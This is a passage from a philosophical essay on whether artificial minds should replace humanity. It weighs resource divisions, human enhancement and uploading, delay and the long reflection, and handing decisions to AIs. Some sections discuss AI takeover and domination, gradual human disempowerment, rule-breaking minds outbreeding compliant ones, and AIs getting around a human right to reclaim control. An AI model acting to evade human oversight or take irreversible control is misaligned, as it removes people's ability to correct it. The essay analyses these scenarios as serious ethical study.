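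One alternative is never to create super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued along these lines, because beings with such strong claims could oblige us to hand over our resources. If we refused to create them, we would lose nothing on the strict person-affecting view, but almost all the value the future could have on the total view. Dividing resources is meant for people who find both answers too extreme, but it can satisfy Agar only if humans can be confident of keeping their share.

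### One galaxy in a hundred billion

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had considered a much smaller human share, supposing that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. An AI that did what was right would then leave nothing for humans, so he suggested reserving the Milky Way for humans and animals, who could thrive there for billions of years and perhaps develop into something better. The AI would still turn a hundred billion other galaxies into hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. He admitted that anyone who preferred this did not always put morality first, but thought they could still give it great weight.

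In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) doubts this. He imagines Bostrom finishing the program for the first superintelligence and choosing between a universe of hedonium and one with the Milky Way set aside. Häggström thinks the other galaxies have no bearing on whether the choice is right, because it doesn't affect them, just as a murderer cannot excuse himself by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are still alive. Within the Milky Way, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ flourishing beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, and Häggström asks whether this would not be far more immoral than anything people have ever done.

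The comparison with murder is unfair in one way, because a murder victim already exists and loses a future, while the 10⁴⁵ beings would never exist to miss anything. But Bostrom could not use this reply in his own example, where the true morality is to maximize pleasure, no matter whose it is.

Fractions seem to matter when we judge people's generosity. Someone with 100 billion dollars who gave away all but one dollar would be keeping the same fraction as Bostrom's preserve, and nobody would accuse them of caring too little about others. But we forgive them for keeping the dollar because it could do so little good. If it could save a million lives, keeping it would be monstrous. If pleasure is all that matters, the Milky Way is much more like a dollar that could save a million lives, so Häggström has the stronger argument. He says that he still shares Bostrom's preference and does not know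 what he would do.

Humans might not get to decide how resources are divided. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers the possibility that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the true morality and obey it. If that morality required maximizing pleasure, building a superintelligence would doom us, even if its programmers had intended to set aside resources for us. He doubts that intelligence leads to such obedience. If he is right, programmers could in principle reserve a galaxy for humans, but they would also have to make sure the AI had the goal of respecting that reserve.

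### A model of the best human share

A simple model shows when it is best to give humans a small share. Suppose the value of the human part of the future is saturating, which means that humans can obtain nearly all of it with a small amount of resources. The value of the artificial part is linear, so twice the resources produce twice the value. If *s* is the fraction of all resources that goes to humans, the total value *U* is:

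U(s) = s/(s + k) + (1 − s)

The value of the human part is s/(s + k), and the value of the artificial part is 1 − s. Each can reach about 1 at most. The constant *k*, set here to one millionth, is the share of resources at which humans have half of the greatest value they could have.

| Human share | Human value | Artificial value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001% | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
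| 0.01% | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.990 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.998 |
| 1% | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.990 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Total value is highest when humans get about 0.1 per cent of the resources. Each extra unit of resources given to humans reduces the value from the artificial part by 1 unit and increases the value from the human part by k/(s + k)². The gain equals the loss when s + k is the square root of *k*, which is 0.001, so the best share is 0.001 minus one millionth, or 0.000999. The total is then about 1.998, almost twice what either side could produce with all the resources.

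Humans would keep a share even if we gave the human part much less weight. At a hundredth of the weight, the best share for humans would fall to about 0.01 per cent, the share Shulman and Bostrom propose. It would reach zero only when the weight had fallen to one millionth.

The result changes if human value is linear too. Suppose that humans turn each unit of resources into half as much value as artificial minds do. If the human share is s, the total value is 0.5s + (1 − s), or 1 − 0.5s, which is highest when humans get nothing. A human share of 0.1 per cent would reduce it from 1 to 0.9995. Even if humans were 99 per cent as efficient as artificial minds, their best share would be zero, because artificial minds would still produce slightly more value from every unit. The best split therefore depends much more on whether human value saturates than on how highly we rate it.

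Extra wealth probably adds less and less comfort, since a tenth house improves a life less than the first. But people want things besides comfort. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies as others collect coins, or insist on a larger monument than a rival's. To such people, 0.01 per cent of the universe would be worth far less than 90 per cent. Today's billionaires are not obviously running out of uses for money. They own about $16 trillion and each year give away only about 6 per cent of what it could earn at a 5 per cent return.

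This is some evidence against assuming that rich humans would be content with a small share. It is weaker evidence about the humane standpoint, because people who were closer to who they wished to be might stop wanting the largest monument, though wanting a longer life is harder to dismiss as a vice.

Bostrom's preserve, the Milky Way, is also small under this model. If the resources are a hundred billion galaxies, one millionth of them is 100,000 galaxies, and the Milky Way alone would give humans only about 0.001 per cent of the value available to them. Bostrom must think humans need much less. If a tenth of a galaxy provided half the value, the Milky Way would provide 91 per cent of it. But the best human share would then be about one millionth, which is still 100,000 galaxies.

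### The lives that nobody would live

A total utilitarian would reject the model because it allows human value to count for as much as all other value. On Häggström's figures, hedonium in one galaxy could support 10⁴⁵ happy beings. A human share of 0.01 per cent would be ten million galaxies, so even this small share could mean losing 10⁵² happy lives.

One reply is that nobody can be certain the total view is right. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in it and gives the remaining 10 per cent to a view on which only the saturating human value matters. If they compare the two views by numbers of lives, the total view far outweighs the other, and would even if they were only 1 per cent confident in it. If they instead score each view's best outcome as 1 and its worst as 0, then weight the scores by their confidence, the best share of resources for humans in the model is about 0.03 per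 cent.

Shulman and Bostrom recognize that the answer depends on the method used to compare moral theories, and find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans. Scoring every view from 0 to 1 ignores how much is at stake, as total utilitarians can object, but the other method lets the theory with the largest numbers decide everything. A theory that gave each human life infinite value would then beat the total view. Neither method is satisfactory, but a small human share would take few resources and would insure against having chosen the wrong theory.

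Bargaining gives total utilitarians a reason to accept the division without doubting their own view. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people will come to agree on what makes a future good, even with superintelligent advice, because they will start from different values and reflect in different ways. They put more hope in trade. A millionaire who badly wants Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them, even though he owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most other owners would rather have his money. Similarly, people with common-sense values could take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to total utilitarians, and each side would get a future very close to the best it could imagine. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of a similar trade between people who want the future to remain recognizably human and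 those who share Faggella's hope for a worthy successor.

The appeal of a deal depends on what would happen without it. Suppose that without a deal, one side would take everything, and each side is equally likely to win. Both can then expect about 50 per cent of what they want. The division gives total utilitarians 99.99 per cent and ordinary humans 90 per cent, so both should accept. Total utilitarians should accept even if they have a 95 per cent chance of winning. Humans with the same chance should refuse, because they would be giving up an expected 95 per cent of what they want for 90 per cent. They would need a larger share, which the other side could give them at little loss to itself.

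But bargaining protects only those who have something to offer. Häggström's programmer has nobody to bargain with and can simply choose, as could an AI that was certain of winning. A human share that depended only on bargaining would therefore be safest while the winner was still unknown, and could disappear afterwards if the winner felt no obligation to keep the agreement.

### Decency towards agents with other values

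An obligation of this kind would have to come from something other than adding up well-being. In an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that utilitarians share a problem with Clippy, the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Both, he says, could make better use of your atoms than you do. He thinks we should be nicer than Clippy, meaning we should give some weight to what other agents want simply because they want it.

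Carlsmith takes an example from a conversation between Yudkowsky and the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yudkowsky asks Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens, whose society he would like to change. Fridman could escape and kill them all. Yudkowsky assumes that Fridman would not, because he is nice, and Fridman eventually agrees. Carlsmith hopes that we can be the sort of agents that aliens would not dread creating.

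In another of his thought experiments, a group of humans like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, but spend all their spare money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it leaves stamp collectors alone. Through hard, skilled and honest work, they then become richer and more powerful than everyone else combined. They still respect other people's rights, and everyone has ample room to live, but most of the universe becomes paperclips.

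Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he insists that it would be a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property, more like one country beating another to uninhabited land than like an invasion. The distinction is useful for dividing resources because it limits what either side may do. Artificial minds could not take our homes merely because they would use the materials better, and we could not attack peaceful artificial minds merely for pursuing projects we found pointless.

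Carlsmith thinks that if artificial moral patients already live among us when people are deciding who should have power, these minds should probably have a say. Excluding them because they are not human would be speciesism, and if having different values from ours were a reason to exclude them, it would also be a reason to exclude many humans. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) similarly warns that insisting our own norms prevail at all costs may be objectionable and unwise.

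Decency gives humans a clearer claim to a secure home than to ten million galaxies. We can say that our bodies and houses are ours, but Carlsmith denies that distant galaxies are ours in any meaningful sense. He also leaves open whether a society could tax rich lovers of paperclips to help a multitude of poor lovers of staples. If a few billion humans held vast resources, crowds of poor artificial minds might demand a similar tax, and it would be hard to call that demand indecent.

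He accepts that respect for boundaries may not be enough for a good future. Everyone could obey the law in a universe that had lost love, joy and even consciousness. Those things will survive only if agents who care about them have enough power to preserve them. This is a reason to give humans more than bare survival, at least until we know whether artificial minds will care about the same things.

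### Living as pets

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we should not want this, however kind the computers were. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's modern version of republicanism, a tradition that understands freedom as having no master. In Pettit's account, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices without having to take account of your interests and opinions. They dominate you even if they never interfere, just as an owner who lets a dog roam the house is still its master and can stop it at any time.

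Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects humans to fail it because we would know that a superintelligence could turn against us, and so would try to please it, much as dogs try to please us. We would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how the superintelligence would react to them.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI with power over us would be a dictator even if it interfered only for our good, because power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can challenge its decisions effectively. An AI that only carried out our decisions would be better, but citizens can also stop a government that ignores them, if necessary by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us would not satisfy him, since it could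 still harm us if it wanted to. It would have to be incapable of wanting to, and he doubts that we could make it so. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests came to differ from ours.

Chin and colleagues offer a standard that is easier to meet, because their account of control does not require control over AI itself. People need to choose and revise their goals, notice and respond to what is happening, have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in their way, and keep the different parts of their organizations working towards compatible ends. Humans with their own territory could meet these conditions when they ran schools or planned cities. They could not meet the capacity condition if a superintelligence got in their way, which is also Sparrow's worry.

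Sparrow's objection is strongest when there is a single superintelligence. If there were many, with laws and courts, any one of them that interfered with humans might have to answer to the others. No citizen of a democracy could defeat an army alone, but we do not usually consider citizens slaves, because they have enforceable rights and some say in how the state uses its power. So a human share would have to include constitutional rights and a vote as well as territory. This would reduce domination without ending it, because humans would still depend on the artificial majority to uphold the constitution, and their votes would carry little weight.

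Replacement would not necessarily be better than domination, even if domination is unavoidable. Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider research that might lead to superintelligence, but he allows that in some circumstances we might have reason to agree to become an AI's pets. People who lack freedom can still love their families, enjoy music and want to go on living. Anyone who disagreed could decline to have children, but would have no right to decide for everyone else.

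### Whether a division would last

Humans could lose their share of resources without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and several colleagues, describes how this might happen through many small changes. As Chin and colleagues summarize it, incentives could lead the economy, culture and states to drift away from what humans want, until people could no longer command resources or meaningfully influence events.

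AI could weaken the incentives to serve human interests. Companies pay people because they need their labour, and would stop if AI did the same work for less. Shulman and Bostrom note that competition could push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which might be too little to keep a human alive. Writers and musicians now have to please human audiences, but AIs that produced most culture for one another would not. Governments have reason to keep their citizens healthy and reasonably content while they depend on them for taxes and soldiers. They would have much less reason to if they got their revenue from AI companies and their security from machines. Each change would also make the others harder to resist, since people without wages have less influence over politicians.

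Kulveit and his colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative if AIs gain so much power that the human share becomes small, and absolute if humans lose the ability to get what they need. A division that gave humans 0.01 per cent of resources would make relative disempowerment permanent from the start. It would succeed only if this never became absolute, but the artificial minds would control nearly everything that could prevent that.

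The agreement might not last even if a majority wanted to keep it. Hendrycks argued that selection favours agents who ignore rules that disadvantage them when they can get away with it. Suppose that one artificial mind in a million does not care about the human share, and that such minds multiply 1 per cent a year faster than the rest. They would make up half the population in about 1,400 years, a very short time in a future that could last billions. Forethought's essay lists this sort of outcome among the things that could prevent a good future, because evolutionary forces would decide what happened, rather than anyone's choice.

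*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes estimating how much influence humans are losing, preventing AI from gaining too much, and strengthening human influence. These safeguards would be most useful early on, while people could still act on the results. For a later stage, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of artificial minds who live well, want to uphold the agreement, and will design their successors to want the same. This majority would help counter selection for rule-breakers if it also policed reproduction.

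We might accept limits on our own reproduction, even though they sound oppressive, if we could multiply as easily as artificial minds. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and have a baby every few minutes, governments would probably ration births or make parents set aside money for each child. If people could copy themselves before an election, the copies might have to share one vote. Shulman and Bostrom use such cases to test whether a rule discriminates unfairly against artificial minds. They also point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. The rhino example would not reassure Sparrow, because rhinos survive only as long as humans choose to let them.

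Designing minds so that they will consent is more troubling. Parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to guarantee that respect. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give an artificial mind some preferences, and may as well choose ones with good results. A mild preference for respecting humans also need not conflict with the mind's other desires. This is a reasonable defence of making minds who are considerate towards humans, though not of making minds who are glad to live badly for our sake. An agreement that gave artificial minds 99.99 per cent of everything would hardly require them to live badly.

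Some successionists would say that these safeguards are futile because, as Sutton argued, succession is inevitable. But even if nobody can stop researchers from building superintelligence, and power goes to the most intelligent, it follows only that humans will become much weaker than AIs. Whether the weaker party disappears depends on what the stronger one wants and which agreements it keeps. Humans have wiped out many species, sometimes without noticing, but have also spent heavily to save others.

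The claim that nobody can stop the research is also doubtful. Sparrow says many writers on superintelligence seem to believe that we will invent anything we can. He points out that nobody worries about genetically modified, super-intelligent tapirs, although they seem as possible as super-intelligent computers. Which inventions we get depends partly on what people choose to fund. He would like the world to treat work on AI as it treats work on chemical and biological weapons, which international law prohibits. A ban on AI work would be harder to enforce because AI promises much larger profits than those weapons do. This makes superintelligence likely, but it doesn't make it inevitable.

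Even if replacement were certain to happen one day, it would still matter when and how. Everyone dies eventually, and we do not think this makes medicine pointless or murder harmless. An agreement with a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing in each century would have about an even chance of lasting 70,000 years, many times the length of recorded history. Billions of people could live good lives in that time, with no reason to regret that the arrangement could not last for ever.

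## Enhancing humans, or postponing the decision

Humans could become the superior beings themselves, without anyone being replaced, if medicine, genetic engineering or computing gave them the long lives, steady moods and quick minds that Shiller wants for artificial creatures. An agreement to divide resources, by contrast, treats humans and artificial minds as separate groups, one of them permanently weaker.

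Enhancement also benefits people who already exist. In the earlier example, raising the 8 billion living people from 60 to the artificial minds' 90 would add 240 billion units. On the strict person-affecting view, all of this counts as a gain, whereas replacement counted as a loss of 16 billion. McMahan's ranking also supports enhancement, since he thinks we have a stronger reason to benefit people who will exist anyway than to create happy people.

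### Repairing minds and building them

One of Shiller's two replies to the idea of enhancing humans instead is that building good new minds will probably be easier than repairing existing ones. Our bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix. A person's character comes from complex interactions between genes and environment, so a treatment that removed one fault might cause a worse one. Psychologists are far from curing our emotional problems, and Shiller thinks people are making much faster progress towards artificial intelligence than towards removing human vices.

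He is probably right that repair is hard. But a doctor treating a depressed patient starts with somebody who is conscious and can say whether the treatment is working, whereas a designer starting from scratch has to get consciousness, pleasure and decent motives right in a mind that nobody yet knows how to check. A failed treatment harms one patient, and others can refuse it, but if a badly designed mind has already replaced humanity, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

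Shiller's point about speed is also less convincing if AI can do the medical research. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence to cure all diseases, reverse ageing and perhaps regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost. This is speculative, but so is Shiller's assumption that we will be able to give artificial minds whatever traits we choose. Anyone who understood minds well enough to design an ideal one would probably also know a lot about improving human minds.

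### Uploading and the cost of a body

Shiller's other reply is that even perfect humans would need more resources than artificial minds. Our bodies need a certain amount of food, which is why farms cover so much of the Earth, and we like plenty of space and property.

Curing our diseases would not change this, but uploading might, because a computer that reproduced the activity of a scanned brain would not need a body. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that machinery around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer, so one star could run about 10²⁵ human minds at once. He supposes that an average star could sustain about 10¹⁰ biological humans, so there could be 10¹⁵ times as many simulated people. Nobody has built such machinery, and the estimates could be badly wrong. But even if the advantage were a billion times smaller,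 a star could support a million uploads for every biological human.

Uploading would therefore remove most of the waste that Shiller complains about, though perhaps not all. An uploaded brain might still spend computing power on circuits that once controlled breathing and digestion. If an artificial mind could enjoy life as much with half the computation, a star would support twice as many artificial minds as uploads, and a strict total utilitarian would still choose them.

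However, uploads could edit themselves and restore a saved copy if a change went badly. This would also weaken Shiller's first reply, because software is much easier to alter than a living brain. After enough editing, an upload might be as efficient and as happy as any mind engineers built from scratch. Shiller thinks that what a creature is made of doesn't matter morally, so he would then have no reason to prefer the engineered mind.

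The doubts about machine consciousness also apply to uploads. If no computer can feel anything, uploading everyone would kill everyone. The mistake would be hard to notice, because the uploads would still say they felt fine.

### Whether an upload is the same person

Even a conscious upload might not be the person whose brain was copied. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica has the traveller's memories. But if the machine failed to destroy the original, the traveller could talk to the replica over an intercom, and it would be hard to believe that they were one person. The same worry applies to an upload made by destroying a brain.

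Parfit thought we should worry less about whether we remain the same person. He described a man whose surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, where either half is enough to preserve his memories and character. Two people wake up, each convinced that he is the original. They can't both be him, since they are two different people, and neither is a better candidate than the other. But if only one half had survived the operation, we would say that the man had lived, and it would be odd if a second success amounted to his death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is not identity but that someone in the future has the right psychological links to the person now, such as memories, intentions and character. He thought any cause of those links would do.

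If Parfit is right, an accurate upload preserves what matters, and a world where everyone had chosen to upload would be much closer to enhancement than to replacement. People who think they are living animals would see that world as a mass suicide that left accurate copies behind. No experiment could settle the dispute, because the upload would remember being the original under either view. That is a strong reason to let each person decide, and to make sure those who keep their bodies can still live well.

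### A hundred generations

Enhancement could also happen so slowly that nobody would ever face such a choice. In one scenario, the first generation removes some inherited diseases, and the tenth has implants that improve memory. By the fortieth, people spend most of their lives inside computers. By the hundredth, they have no bodies, share their thoughts directly and have never felt jealousy or romantic love. There are no longer any humans in the biological sense, although nobody has died to make room for these descendants, and every generation has raised the next and been proud of it.

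A company might instead build minds exactly like those of the hundredth generation, and humans might immediately let those minds take their place. Both histories end with the same kind of beings, but only the second looks like replacement.

Parfit distinguished two psychological relations within a single life that can also be applied across generations. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering what you did yesterday. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. An old man may remember nothing of being five, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being twenty, and so on. If each generation kept 98 per cent of what its parents were like and cared about, parents and children would hardly notice the difference. But only about half would remain after 35 generations, 13 per cent after 100, and less than 2 per cent after 200. Continuity would be unbroken,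 but there would be almost no connectedness between the first generation and the last.

If continuity is enough, the hundredth generation is enhanced humanity, but if connectedness matters, enhancement gradually becomes replacement, with no single generation in which the change occurs. Parfit made a similar point by imagining surgeons who replace some proportion of his cells to make him more like Greta Garbo. With a few cells replaced he is still Parfit, and with all of them replaced the patient is a copy of Garbo, but it is hard to believe that any single cell makes the difference.

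We can still tell the ends apart, and we can ask what was bad about replacement. If the objection was that people lost their lives or had to give up their children, it doesn't apply to the hundred generations. Panickssery could accept the last generation and reject the company's identical minds, because only the last generation belongs to her line of descent. But someone who wanted love and humour to survive would have to judge both groups by the same standard, and might be disappointed by both. An unbroken line of willing parents shows that nobody was pushed aside, but it doesn't guarantee a good result, since the line could gradually lead to beings that felt nothing.

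*Humble Superintelligence* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) suggests that superintelligent AI might itself be humanity, or much of what is worth preserving in humanity, and so count as "our worthy descendants". Schwitzgebel accepts a significant chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, and gives the possibility of such descendants as one reason why it might not destroy everything we care about. His suggestion is plausible for a superintelligence that grew out of human minds over several generations. An AI that a company trained on human writing might have many direct links to us, through our language and ideas, but it would not be connected to us by a chain of parents and children.

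Calling such an AI a descendant also doesn't tell us how it came to power. A man who murders his grandparents for their house is still their descendant, but they have lost their lives.

### A choice that can wait

Nobody has to decide today whether the minds of the hundredth generation, or a company's version of them, would be a good end for humanity. If humanity continues for another century, it can still make way for artificial minds then, but if it makes way now and the successors prove disappointing, it will be very hard to bring back. This is a reason to wait, even for someone who thinks replacement would probably be good.

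Suppose again that the right successors would be worth 60, the wrong ones 0, and the present course 10, and that the available successors seem equally likely to be right or wrong. Replacing humanity now is worth 30 on average. If we wait until we know, and replace humanity only if the successors are right, the average rises to 35, because we keep the 10 when they are wrong. Waiting remains the better choice unless it adds more than about a 14 per cent chance that humanity destroys itself and leaves nothing. If we were already 90 per cent sure of the successors, waiting would be worth 55 and replacing humanity now 54, so an added risk of about 2 per cent would cancel the advantage of waiting.

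The example assumes that we would learn the answer. Another century of argument about consciousness might leave us as unsure as we are now, and then waiting would have gained nothing. The example also treats replacement as completely irreversible. Artificial minds might be able to raise humans from frozen embryos, but this would not restore the people who had died, or their families and customs. The successors would also have to want to do it, and they might not care enough to try if they turned out to be unfeeling machines, which is when restoring humanity would matter most.

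A peaceful replacement would be easier to reverse at first than a violent one. If people stopped having children, they would have several decades to change their minds, until the youngest of them were too old to have any. That would give humanity some time to get to know its successors, but only as long as the last generation still had enough power and resources to start again.

### The long reflection

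Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a much longer wait, which Ord calls the Long Reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes his description from *The Precipice* (2020). Ord wants humanity to first reach "existential security", when its long-term potential is no longer in danger. People could then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire" before choosing among possible futures.

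During this period, people would put off ambitious projects that they might not be able to reverse, such as arranging the resources of the universe to suit one set of values. Replacing humanity would be such a project. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects estimates of how long the period should last. Ord suggested centuries or more, others tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million.

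A million years is about 40,000 human generations. If each generation kept 98 per cent of what its parents were like, the people who finally decided would have almost nothing in common with us. A very long reflection would therefore not preserve humanity as it is now, and people might drift into the outcome they were supposed to be considering.

Robin Hanson opposed a long reflection in a reply titled *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. Postponing the decision requires everyone to wait, which is a practical problem. Schwitzgebel points out that if one person can bring about an outcome alone, it may happen even though 99 per cent of people prefer something else. If a hundred organizations could each build a successor, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of deciding to, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. To prevent this for thousands of years, some authority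 would have to watch all the organizations, and it could also use that power to impose its own answer or stop the discussion.

AI developers' pauses in 2026 lasted weeks. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It also stopped training its most capable models for 11 days starting in September (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest AI model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

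### What waiting costs

On the total view, delay loses an enormous amount of value, because stars are burning fuel that could support happy lives. In 2003, Bostrom calculated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain 10¹³ stars. If each star powered 10²⁵ simulated minds, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. If all the people were biological, the loss would still be more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

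Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, even though these figures seem to demand the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Losing 1 per cent of a billion-year future means losing 10 million years. By the same reasoning, even MacAskill's million years would be worthwhile if they made a good future about a tenth of a percentage point more likely.

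Bostrom defined existential risk as the risk that something will wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Flourishing artificial successors could fulfil that potential without us, so his argument doesn't defend humanity as such. But it gives successionists who accept the total view a strong reason for patience, because a thousand-year delay in creating the right successors would lose very little value compared with filling the galaxies with the wrong ones.

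Bostrom recognized that the person-affecting view gives a different answer, since people now alive will die of old age while everyone waits. In his 2026 paper, he estimates that 170,000 people die every day and that the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it at once would then increase the average person's expected remaining life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

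Bostrom compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. When he allows for a delay in which researchers make it safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

A simpler calculation shows why people disagree so much about delay. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 620 million would die in ten years, or 8 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence built now had an 80 per cent chance of going well. People who cared only about those already alive should then wait ten years only if waiting would raise that chance to about 87 per cent. A total utilitarian who expected the future to last a billion years would wait for a far smaller improvement,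 since ten years is one part in a hundred million of that future.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism, which Häggström calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

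Even from that standpoint, the paper gives no reason to hurry replacement. The people who would be saved are humans, and they gain nothing if humanity disappears. They would benefit from getting better medicine soon. If people could build a superintelligence that cured ageing and still left them in charge, they could spend the next thousand years deciding whether to have successors, without anyone dying of old age in the meantime. The person-affecting view therefore rejects replacement, though it may favour building superintelligence soon. The total view may favour replacement but recommends patience.

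### Waiting for ever

People could also wait so long that they never build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the wait to genetically engineer geniuses who could help humanity through the transition.

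Soares thinks that giving up superintelligence permanently would be a tragedy. He expects that without it, aliens or alien-built AIs would eventually overpower us, and he roughly guesses the odds at four to one. Even if nobody disturbed us, he thinks the future would probably be many times worse than one with a superintelligence that shared our ideals. Human minds can hold only a few things in working memory at once, and they might take an immense time to find what a better mind would find quickly, or might never find it. He also imagines that a friendly superintelligence might set up safeguards and then return many of the choices to us.

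The guess about aliens is highly speculative, but Soares's main point doesn't depend on it. A permanent ban would deny people treatments they badly want, and on the total view it could waste most of the galaxies' potential value. A ban would be easier to reverse than human extinction, because a later generation could repeal it. But a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban for centuries might also be strong enough to prevent its repeal.

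### Letting reflective AIs decide

If humans are too slow or too selfish to reflect well, they could ask better minds to do it for them. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. They could be kinder and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with dangers that leave no time for debate. They might also notice moral mistakes that we cannot see, as past societies could not see theirs. If an AI only told us about these mistakes, we might ignore it, just as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong often go on eating it.

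The essay sets demanding conditions for this handoff. Before AIs take over most decisions, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not hiding other motives. The AIs should be far more intelligent than humans, be excellent at philosophy, have stable preferences but be willing to change them for good reasons, and have done well at less important work, such as running a company. If there are objective moral truths, the AIs should act on them, and if not, they should look for a compromise between the values people would hold after reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a future without a handoff would achieve less than a tenth of that.

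A handoff would immediately settle who decides. It could still leave humanity's survival undecided, and AIs that really were open-minded might be in no hurry to do anything irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog wants them to be wary of fixing any values permanently, and says that if the handoff happens early, there should ideally be a legal process for humans to take back control. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that leaving power with humans has its own dangers, since humans have often made harmful institutions last for a very long time. But a superintelligence could defend itself better than any human government has been able to.

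This legal process is also in tension with the essay's objection to a human veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares giving humans a veto to letting an amateur overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, and expects people to resist the moral improvements they most need. If so, people would use a right to take back control just when the AIs recommended something radical. The AIs would then either respect that right, which would give humans a veto, or get around it, which would mean the handoff was irreversible.

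The chess comparison is also a poor guide to deciding whether AI should replace us. Carlsen and the amateur both want to win, and after enough games we can tell whose moves were better. Humans and AIs might disagree about what counts as winning. If an AI recommended replacing us, its record of running companies well would be very weak evidence that we should trust it, and we would have no earlier replacements to learn from.

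Schwitzgebel describes a superintelligence that is humble, cautious and unwilling to act alone. It would be like a philosophy professor who knows far more than her students but accepts that one of them might be right about a passage in Kant. If it thought a change was for the best, it would try a small step, see how others reacted and seek their approval before going further. It would often hold back from what it thought best if that would be too disruptive. Such an AI could believe it would be best to replace humanity and still leave us alone. But Schwitzgebel also imagines it valuing humans as a nature lover values wild animals, and a commenter objects that this attitude could give an AI almost unlimited licence to manage or experiment on us.

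People could reduce these dangers by keeping control over humanity's survival in any handoff to AIs. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. If humans also kept the right to decide whether to keep having children, the AIs could fill distant galaxies with happy minds without waiting for that decision. And if people eventually chose to be replaced, successors would be ready to take over.
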